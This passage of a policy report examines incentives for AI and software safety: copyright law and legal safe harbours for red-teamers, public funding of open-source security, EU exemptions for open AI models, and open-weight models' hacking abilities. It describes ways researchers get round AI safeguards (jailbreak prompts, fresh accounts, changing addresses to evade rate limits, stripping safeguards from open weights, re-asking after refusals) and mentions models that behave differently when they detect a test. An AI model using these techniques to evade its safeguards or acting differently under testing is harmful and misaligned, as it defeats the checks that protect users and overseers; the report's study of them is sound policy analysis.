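Tying the reward to sales also directs research towards the most profitable drugs instead of the ones children most need. A drug that already has generic competitors has no protection left to extend. The FDA acknowledged in its 2001 report that some types of drugs and some age groups still lacked adequate studies.

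Sinha and colleagues suggest that the government could fund the research directly or pay a fixed amount for each completed study. A payment of $50 million would have exceeded the average cost for the four cancer drugs by $11 million and been about a sixth of what exclusivity brought in.

### What could replace exclusivity in AI?

Congress can easily offer a drug company six more months of exclusivity because a regulator already decides when generic copies may go on sale. American AI developers generally don't need a licence to sell a model, so Congress has no such date to postpone. Competitors also sell their own models with similar abilities, rather than exact copies. It is also not conclusively settled whether copyright protects generative AI models, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024).

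To create a protected period, a government would have to keep competing models off the market. That would be extremely expensive for customers and would increase the reward for being first, which could make a race more dangerous. Adding six months to a developer's patents would offer too little reward, because the extra months would start 20 years after the application, when the invention would probably be worthless.

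Saving developers time could be a more useful reward. Arbel suggests giving companies that lead on safety faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. These could be valuable to a developer in a hurry and cost taxpayers little, although it is odd to reward safety with lighter checks.

A fixed payment would copy the best part of the paediatric programme at a lower cost. An agency such as the UK AI Security Institute could ask a developer in writing to study a specific question, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The agency would pay a set amount for completing and publishing the study, whatever the result. It would have to estimate the cost in advance, but it would know exactly how much it was spending.

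### Legal protection for outside testers

Copyright law may also discourage outsiders from testing the safety of AI systems. Section 1201 of the US copyright code makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research, but it may not cover tests for bias or other harmful output.

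In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security companies asked for an exemption for research on whether AI is trustworthy. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of the research. Opponents included film and software groups, some of which feared the exemption would cover Blu-ray players containing AI.

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, even though it called the research socially important and thought it would probably count as fair use. It concluded that section 1201 wasn't what was hindering the researchers.

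| Barrier on an AI service | How researchers get past it | Why the Office thought section 1201 didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Open a new account or use a colleague's | They still log in with valid details |
| Limits on the rate of requests | Wait between requests or change internet address | Waiting obeys the limit, and changing address probably isn't circumvention |
| Filters and safety training | Write "jailbreak" prompts that avoid them | The system processes these prompts like any others |

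The Office saw the companies' control of their own services as the real obstacle. A developer can ban a researcher for breaking its terms of use, and a copyright exemption wouldn't restore the account. Developers can also change a model during a study without saying so, or stop giving researchers technical information about its answers.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency disagreed. It thought that certain prompts could violate section 1201 and that fear of the law was discouraging researchers (Federal Register, 2024). The Librarian accepted the refusal but urged Congress to look at the issue more broadly.

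The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* is more positive about the decision. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) If a developer sues a researcher over a jailbreak prompt, the researcher can now cite the Office's reasoning. This protects researchers less than an exemption would, because the Office relied on limited evidence and a court could disagree.

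The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence for the next round, which is already under way. The Office plans to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, and those renewed would last until October 2030.

#### A promise not to sue or ban researchers

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more direct solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and report problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those researchers' accounts for doing so (a technical safe harbour).

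The second promise matters because, as the paper puts it, "Legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions". A researcher who depends on an account for other work may avoid a test that could get it suspended, even if a lawsuit is unlikely. The paper also notes that independent research concentrated on Meta's models, which researchers could download and test without fear of a ban.

Developers reasonably object that an attacker may type exactly the same prompt as a researcher and can claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that the developer doesn't choose its own critics. This would work better for planned studies than for flaws found by accident.

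The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and several leading developers have signed it. Signatories agree not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as leaving users' private data alone. However, this protection seems to cover only evaluators the developer has already accepted, not uninvited critics.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says company policies for reporting flaws generally exclude problems that aren't about security, such as discrimination. Companies can also withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had paused external safety testing.

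Lawmakers have mostly worked on protecting researchers from hacking laws. The newsletter describes an active proposal to reform Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and an earlier issue lists a Latvian consultation on a legal safe harbour for security researchers. These changes could protect researchers from prosecution, but they wouldn't stop a developer from closing a researcher's account. To address that, a government could make a technical safe harbour a condition of a safety tax credit or another benefit, at almost no extra public cost.

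## Does public funding make open-source software safer?

Public money has helped people find and fix flaws in open-source software, but nobody appears to have shown that funded projects suffer fewer break-ins than similar unfunded ones. The programme with the best measurements, an American prize contest, mostly used flaws its organisers had planted. Much of the evidence also predates 2026, when AI systems began finding flaws faster than volunteers could deal with them.

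### Why widely used code can lack paid maintainers

Anyone can use open-source software for free, so each company that depends on it can leave the upkeep to someone else. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same library, and a maintainer who costs $150,000 a year would save each of them $1,000 in expected losses. Together they would save $1 million, but no company would save enough to justify hiring the maintainer alone. Published safety methods have the same problem, though with far fewer users.

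Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency surveyed more than 500 open-source maintainers and found that a third earned nothing from the work, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). Governments rely on this free labour too. Germany is spending €108 million over four years to move federal websites to a system written in PHP, a programming language for websites. According to Bergmann's *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (2026), the nonprofit PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, received $730,534 from all its contributors in 2025. That is less than 1% of Germany's four-year budget for the move.

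AI systems inherit flaws from open-source software because a model is only one part of a product. Ordinary code reads files, handles logins and passes requests to the model, and an attacker who breaks into that code may not need to trick the model. Products also often share this code. Five of the seven finalists in the American contest used LiteLLM, an open-source library that sends requests to different companies' models, so one flaw in it could have affected all five.

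### How a flaw in PHP reached much of the web

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released an emergency fix for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. Nearly 70% of websites needed the update, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). In one of the flaws, when a web request used up its memory allowance at an unlucky point, PHP sometimes kept half-finished data and later used it as if it were complete. An attacker could use the resulting errors to run their own code.

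In 2024, the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first outside security audit in more than ten years. The security company Quarkslab spent two months on it, but the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 issues, 17 of them relevant to security, and reports that the developers dealt with all of them.

A developer working for the foundation noticed the first signs of the memory flaw, which wasn't one of the 27, while fixing something Quarkslab had found, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could yet show how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older software or forcing changes to many add-ons. PHP's security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, and its few experts had other work,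 so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The foundation's security staff then made it their top priority, and the fix came out ten weeks later. The foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the problem full time. It is seeking sponsors, so it has an interest in saying this, but it also blames the delay on how the team makes decisions.

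German authorities took websites offline as a precaution, including the state of Hesse's home page and police reporting sites. Banks in Japan also went offline. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that attackers had made millions of attempts a day after the fix, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in. The danger may last for years. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the fix, partly because old versions of PHP no longer get updates.

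The German audit gave PHP about two years' warning, which the project largely failed to use. On paper, all 27 issues it found had been dealt with, but the worst flaw remained open. Funding an audit improves safety much less if nobody has the time and authority to carry out a difficult repair.

### Maintenance contracts in Germany

The Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a government fund in 2022, hires maintainers and specialist companies under contract. By the end of 2024, it had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects. It looks for software that is widely used, hard to replace and short of support. It pays for audits and for routine work such as replacing old code, writing tests and making software releases more secure.

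A contract can pay for work that volunteers tend to avoid, and it doesn't reward anyone for reporting more flaws. But its results are harder to count, because a developer who rewrites a risky part of a library may prevent flaws that no one will ever see. The agency therefore needs technical staff to judge whether the work was worth doing.

Knebel (2026), in *Der Staat fährt schwarz. Oktober 2026 im E-Government-Rückblick*, compares German public bodies to passengers who ride without a ticket. Knebel suggests that these bodies buy maintenance through their ordinary software contracts. They would also need a list of the components in each system, because an authority that doesn't know what it runs can do little in an emergency except shut the system down.

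### Bug bounties in the European Union

A bug bounty pays people who find and report flaws. The EU's FOSSA pilots began in 2015 with €1 million and received €2 million for a second edition, according to Spadafora's *EU to fund bug bounty program for top open-source software*. The first edition funded security audits of the password manager KeePass and the Apache web server, the two most popular choices in a public survey of 3,282 people.

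A survey is a poor way to find neglected code, because few people can name a library used inside another program. For the second edition, the European Commission selected 15 programs that EU institutions used widely. In ranking programs, officials also considered their importance to security and their exposure to ordinary users. The list included glibc, a basic library that most people who depend on it have never heard of.

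By May 2019, researchers had reported 474 bugs, and the projects had accepted 131, including 15 serious ones (Przybyszewski 2019, slides). PortSwigger's *EU-funded vulnerability disclosure platform paid out more than $220k over 18 months* gives later totals of more than 200 bugs, 70 of them serious, for just over €200,000 in rewards.

That is about €1,000 per bug in rewards alone, which understates the full cost. Rewards were only about a tenth of the second edition's budget, and the figure leaves out the time maintainers spent on reports they rejected. If those 343 reports took an hour each, maintainers spent more than eight working weeks on them, normally without pay. It's also unclear how many of the bugs someone would have reported without a reward.

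### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, and its health counterpart ARPA-H ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that found and patched software flaws without human help. The prizes totalled $29.5 million, and DARPA (2024) required teams to release their systems as open source before accepting any money.

A semifinal reduced 42 teams to seven. For the final, each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. The organisers chose 24 open-source projects that matter to infrastructure or health care. They planted new flaws based on old ones, so that the answers wouldn't already be in a language model's training data. A patch earned three to six points, more than the one or two for proving that a flaw existed.

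| Flaws | Total | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, semifinal (2024) | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) |
| Planted, final (2025) | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real, final, in C code | Unknown | 6 | 0 |
| Real, final, in Java code | Unknown | 12 | 11 |

DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses 70 planted flaws, which lowers the results to 77% found and 61% patched. Zhang and colleagues note that the organisers left five projects out of the scoring, which may explain the difference in totals.

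The results on real flaws are a better guide to the software people use, and they were more modest. Teams patched none of the six real flaws in C, a language used for much basic software, and the maintainers had found and fixed one of those six in parallel. Nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives an average cost of about $152 per task. A successful task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning from another tool, or a report linking these. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, enough for about 2,360 tasks at that price, so many tasks must have concerned the same flaws. They patched 54 flaws, planted and real, which works out to about $6,600 per flaw, excluding the prizes, the years of development and the time maintainers need to check a patch.

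Mistakes also hurt the teams less than they would hurt a volunteer. A team that was right only half the time lost 6% of its points on a challenge. Most finalists did better, but two got fewer than a third of their submitted patches right. A project that received such patches would have to reject at least two for every one it could use.

After the final, the government added $1.4 million for teams that show they have deployed their systems in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. The money rewards adoption, which the contest couldn't measure.

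### Open tools for testing AI

Public money also pays for open tools for AI safety itself. The best known is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024. A user supplies the tasks, the steps and tools a model may use, and the scoring method. Inspect then runs the same test on models from different companies and records what happened. Because government staff build it, Inspect is more a public service than an incentive, but it makes testing cheaper for anyone who chooses to do it.

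METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, have both adopted Inspect. METR had previously built its own system, Vivaria, so public spending replaced private work. This was probably an advantage because METR's engineers could work on new tests instead of maintaining a separate tool, though replacing private work would normally count against a subsidy.

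Adoption of Inspect is good evidence that testers find it useful, but weak evidence that AI systems have become safer, because a developer can run a test, find a problem and release the model anyway. Developers can also use Inspect to measure ordinary capabilities such as coding. Download counts are weaker evidence still, since automated systems may download the same package thousands of times. Better evidence would be a record of tests that led a developer to delay a release or add a safeguard.

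A shared tool can also spread mistakes. If Inspect scored a certain kind of answer wrongly, several organisations could reach the same false conclusion, and their agreement would make that conclusion look more reliable. Inspect therefore needs steady maintenance as much as PHP does.

### When finding flaws became cheap

Bounties and contests work best when flaws are hard to find. In early 2026, the project behind the download tool curl ended its bounty because it was receiving too many poor AI-generated reports. Report quality then improved, a change that Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, dates to that spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected users access to models that were much better at finding flaws.

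OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70. If each takes half a day, the work has grown from less than five days a month to 35, more than one full-time job. Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, complained that different researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between July and October 2026 and dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

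Maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Some companies have begun to check AI-generated bug findings before sending them to maintainers. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

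Paying only for fixes might not be enough. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that checking a report takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick. In PHP's case, the fix was the hard part. A salary can cover either kind of work, but a payment for each patch would leave most of curl's extra work unpaid.

Curl's experience also casts doubt on public bounties. The project began receiving many good reports again after it stopped paying for them, so a government that offered rewards now might mostly pay for reports that people would have submitted anyway. The comparison is imperfect because AI improved during the same months.

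### Have funders moved from discovery to repair?

Some funders have shifted towards funding repairs, though the amount is hard to trace. The clearest case is a grant from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation security project that technology companies fund. The PHP Foundation (2026) used it to create a full-time post for sorting reports and helping projects fix flaws. The grant covers only six months, but the memory flaw was fixed about two years after its first signs.

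Public funders have made broader plans. The Sovereign Tech Agency invited bids until March 2026 to expand its programme for making open-source projects more resilient, which it has used since 2023. In June, the EU announced a plan to mobilise €2 billion over seven years, according to FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026). The plan includes a fund for maintaining critical software, but the €2 billion must also cover every other measure in the EU's open-source strategy. An earlier proposal was for a European fund devoted to maintenance and security, with at least €350 million, also over seven years.

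The US government launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 to coordinate the reporting and patching of software flaws. The White House said it would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which suggests that maintainers will get little new money.

Companies have moved faster, announcing at least five joint projects within about two months. IBM and Red Hat say their $5 billion project, Lightwell, is meant to protect the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use, so code that matters mainly to others may still depend on volunteers or public money.

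### Counting flaws

The number of flaws fixed is a better measure of safety than the amount of money spent, but it can still mislead. A project that published five flaws last year and 50 this year may have become worse, or people may have searched it more carefully. In 2026 more careful searching is usually the more likely explanation, because AI tools for finding flaws have improved so much.

Duplicate reports can help estimate how many flaws remain in a program. Suppose one group finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 20 are the same. The second group found half of the flaws the first group found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. Since it found 30, the total is about 60. Together the groups have found 50, so about ten remain. The estimate is too low if both groups use the same AI model and tend to miss the same flaws.

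A funder could commission two such searches before a maintenance contract and two more afterwards, then compare the flaws that remain. It would need to do the same for projects that narrowly missed a contract, since better tools would otherwise affect the result. None of the German, EU or American programmes appears to have published such a comparison. The European Commission's planned indicators include the share of critical components that receive support, which does not measure whether the software becomes safer.

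### Does public money replace company money?

Companies may give less to a project once a government supports it. What happened with PHP is mildly reassuring. After the German-funded audit, a company-funded grant paid for the new security post, and several security companies examined the code. But the companies seem to have acted because AI was finding serious flaws, and they might have given even more if Germany had paid nothing.

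Some companies would like governments to contribute. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, helped pay for a study by OpenForum Europe on extending Germany's model to the whole EU. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) argues instead that corporations should contribute money and people.

A government could reduce the risk of displacement by matching what companies give. If it added €1 for each €1 from industry, a project would lose €200,000 when a company withdrew €100,000, so companies couldn't count on taxpayers to fill the gap. Matching would do little for components that no company has noticed, which would still need direct contracts.

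## Do legal exemptions for open AI models help or harm safety?

Legal exemptions for open AI models have probably had little direct effect on safety so far. The EU's exemption, the clearest example, spares developers some paperwork and doesn't apply to the most powerful models. It is harder to say whether governments should encourage developers to publish the weights of powerful models, and the evidence on that changed a lot in 2026.

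### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four main duties for companies that supply these models in the EU, and lifts two of them for open models. A related rule exempts open developers based outside the EU from having a representative there. These exemptions end if a model has "systemic risk", meaning it could cause harm on a large scale. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the extra duties that then apply.

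| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records of training, testing and results for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
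| Test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the idea that an open model is already transparent, because anyone can see its weights, architecture and usage instructions. Open developers still have the copyright and training-data duties because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what it was trained on. But publishing the weights doesn't reveal which dangers the developer tested for either, and the exemption removes the duty to record that.

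The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain which models count as free and open. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids sharing, or requires very large companies to get separate permission. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the developer also can't make money from the model, and that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

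A licence can still restrict dangerous uses. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that developers may include reasonable terms to protect public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms may influence a law-abiding company but are unlikely to deter a criminal.

Models with systemic risk lose the exemption because openness can replace some documents but doesn't reduce a model's danger. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure, even if they are open. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 53 unchanged.

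### One model on each side of the line

The law presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) times the number of tokens in the training text.

Apertus, a Swiss public model, appears to qualify for the exemption. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the consortium trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took an estimated 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is below the threshold, and the licence allows any use. Under the exemption, the consortium doesn't have to appoint an EU representative, which it would otherwise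 need because Switzerland isn't in the EU. The remaining duties should take it little work, because it has already published its data.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Meta also used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, nearly four times the limit, so the model would not qualify even with a more generous licence. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Orrick.

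Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the strongest open models when it came out, but its estimated training compute is less than half the figure for Apertus. It has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens of text took an estimated 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. The Commission can classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk, but this is not automatic.

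People who modify an open model seldom take on its developer's duties. The guidelines suggest treating them as the provider of a new model if they use more than a third of the original training compute, but someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less. Regulators could still argue that removing safeguards meets the guidelines' underlying test, which is whether the change significantly affects the model's abilities or systemic risk.

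### American support for open models

The US government has supported open models mostly by encouraging them and declining to restrict them. In 2024, a Commerce Department agency reviewed open-weight models and advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them. The review focused on marginal risk, the danger that openness adds to what closed models already pose. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, with a section on encouraging open models.

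Later measures have been modest. In January 2026, the agency that handles much of federal purchasing told its project teams to write new custom software in public from the start, but this covers the government's own code, not AI models. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports that Washington debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants much more active support for open models. Writing for the firm in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) report that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and argue that whoever supplies open models will influence the norms of the AI systems built on them. They want the government to consider open models when it buys AI, fund research on them, and give start-ups and researchers cheap computing power.

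The firm has a financial interest in these policies. It invests in AI start-ups, which save money when they can build on free models, and it has backed companies that release open models, including Mistral. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but the companies it invests in also face the Chinese competition it worries about.

Ramaswamy and Perault argue that governments should punish people who use a model to cause harm, and that developers of open models shouldn't be liable for misuse by others. This works reasonably well when a company sells a harmful product, since regulators can find the company, but much worse when a criminal in another country runs the model on a private computer.

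### How openness can make AI safer

The best-supported benefit is to research. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that some safety research, including some of the institute's own, requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who study what happens inside a model can't do much of that work through a chat window. Those who work with open weights also don't risk the account bans described earlier.

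Ramaswamy and Perault add that more people can look for flaws when code is open. The argument is weaker for AI models, because nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. Inspection is also incomplete without the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Apertus is unusual in providing this information.

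Open models can also make their users less dependent on a few firms. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone, and the developer can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos model. A foreign security team would have lost access to Mythos but could have kept using its own copy of an open model.

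This benefits users more clearly than it benefits everyone else. Free AI models also let more developers enter the market, and in some of the racing models described earlier, adding competitors increases the danger.

### What happens when nobody can take a model back

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix its safeguards when someone gets around them. It loses these options when it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

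Tests in 2026 suggest that the remaining safeguards on some leading open models are very weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get around the safeguards on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The techniques worked in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but all of them failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. But AISI, which sells no models, had similar results with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again.

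The best demonstration of possible harm involves Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out the flaws and wrote attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Just opening a malicious web page could have let an attacker read a user's files and steal their passwords. The researchers needed about $1,000 of computing power.

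This evidence weakens the marginal-risk argument of 2024, which treated much of the added danger from open models as speculative. An open model now adds some danger even when a closed model is equally capable, because the closed model's owner can block an attacker. But the evidence doesn't measure real damage, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

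Moonshot tried to reduce this danger before releasing a model. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it made the model available through its own services and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to train it to hack. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

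The company then tested versions trained with and without the removal. Each version had three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
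| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One possible reason is that Moonshot AI started filtering late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training, so the company was filtering new training data for a model that already knew a lot about software.

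Moonshot's defence is that open weights shouldn't extend what the most capable AI hackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also says open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software. The first argument leaves out the fact that developers of closed models can block attackers.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported independent tests on simulated company networks. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. On one small network, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 didn't. Neither model broke into the most difficult network. A successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin.

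These networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also couldn't test the version without the data removal, so nobody outside Moonshot knows how much difference the removal made. Still, the released model was clearly good at hacking, which suggests that filtering at this stage isn't enough by itself.

### How far open models are behind

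The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have an open equivalent. Estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far an open model lags by finding the first public closed model that matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

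| Source and date | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI measured a gap in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. K3.1 Pro fits AISI's newer range, since its weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. These figures all compare public models, so they understate the closed laboratories' private lead.

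A few months is a short time to repair software, as the ten-week wait for PHP's fix showed.

The lag may also depend partly on what closed developers do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If that's true, each new closed model helps its open competitors catch up, and limiting access to closed models might lengthen the lag.

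### Could the exemption depend on safety?

The EU exemption currently rewards only openness. A developer that tests its model carefully gets the same relief as one that does no tests, as long as both licences qualify and neither model has systemic risk. US encouragement of open models doesn't seem to depend on testing either.

A conditional exemption could require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. The tests would have to include a version with its safeguards removed, since attackers will remove them. The developer would publish the results and, if it had filtered the training data, a comparison like Moonshot's. It would get the exemption only if the model stayed below a set level of danger.

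Where that level is set matters more than the filtering. K3.1 Pro would pass a rule that only required developers to filter their data. By Moonshot's figures, it would also pass a rule that no model may be better at hacking than the best one already open, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. It would fail a rule that no open model may solve more than half the tasks. Moonshot's own principle compares open models with closed ones, so the permitted level rises whenever closed models improve.

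Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this exemption. Maier comes closest, suggesting that other developers could be asked to report the same comparison as Moonshot, but he doesn't link this to a legal benefit. AISI recommends combining safeguards in training, auditing and access, but it doesn't propose a reward for doing so either.

Ramaswamy and Perault would probably object. They warn against "bans in disguise", rules that open developers can't realistically follow, such as a duty to revoke an irrevocable licence. They also oppose rules that burden open developers more than others, and cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to guard against certain harmful changes to their models and take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Open developers have little control over what happens after release,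 but they can test a model before release, while they still have the only copy. Ramaswamy and Perault also accept conditions on public money, since they suggest that governments require funded researchers to publish their data and results.

The computing for such tests needn't cost much. AISI estimates that one long hacking test of GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so ten attempts on each of three simulated networks would cost roughly $1,400. Building the networks and hiring people who can interpret the results would cost far more. A small developer might find it cheaper to give up the exemption and write the two sets of documents, unless a public agency provided the tests.

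In the EU, the condition would also miss the most powerful models, which must already be tested because of their systemic risk. It would mainly affect models like K2 that are capable for their training compute. It could do more in the United States if the government attached it to the cheap computing power that Andreessen Horowitz wants for start-ups. But a developer that doesn't need the help could ignore the condition, and so could one in Beijing that publishes its weights worldwide.

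## What have grants, public purchasing and awards achieved?

Public grants have paid for at least 90 AI safety projects in Britain and the United States since 2023, but none of the programmes appears to have published an evaluation of whether the work made AI systems safer. Evidence from other fields is encouraging for small early grants to young companies, mixed for grants to universities, and weak for two recognition schemes that Arbel offers as models for AI.

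### Paying for effort or paying for results

Economists call grants "push" funding because they pay for effort in advance, and call prizes and purchase commitments "pull" funding because they pay only for results.

Suppose ten teams could each spend $1 million on a safety problem, and each would have a 10% chance of solving it. Grants to all ten would cost $10 million and produce at least one solution 65% of the time. If the funder offers one prize instead, each team has about a 6.5% chance of winning, so the prize must be about $15.4 million for the teams to expect to break even. The funder pays it 65% of the time, so the average cost is again $10 million.

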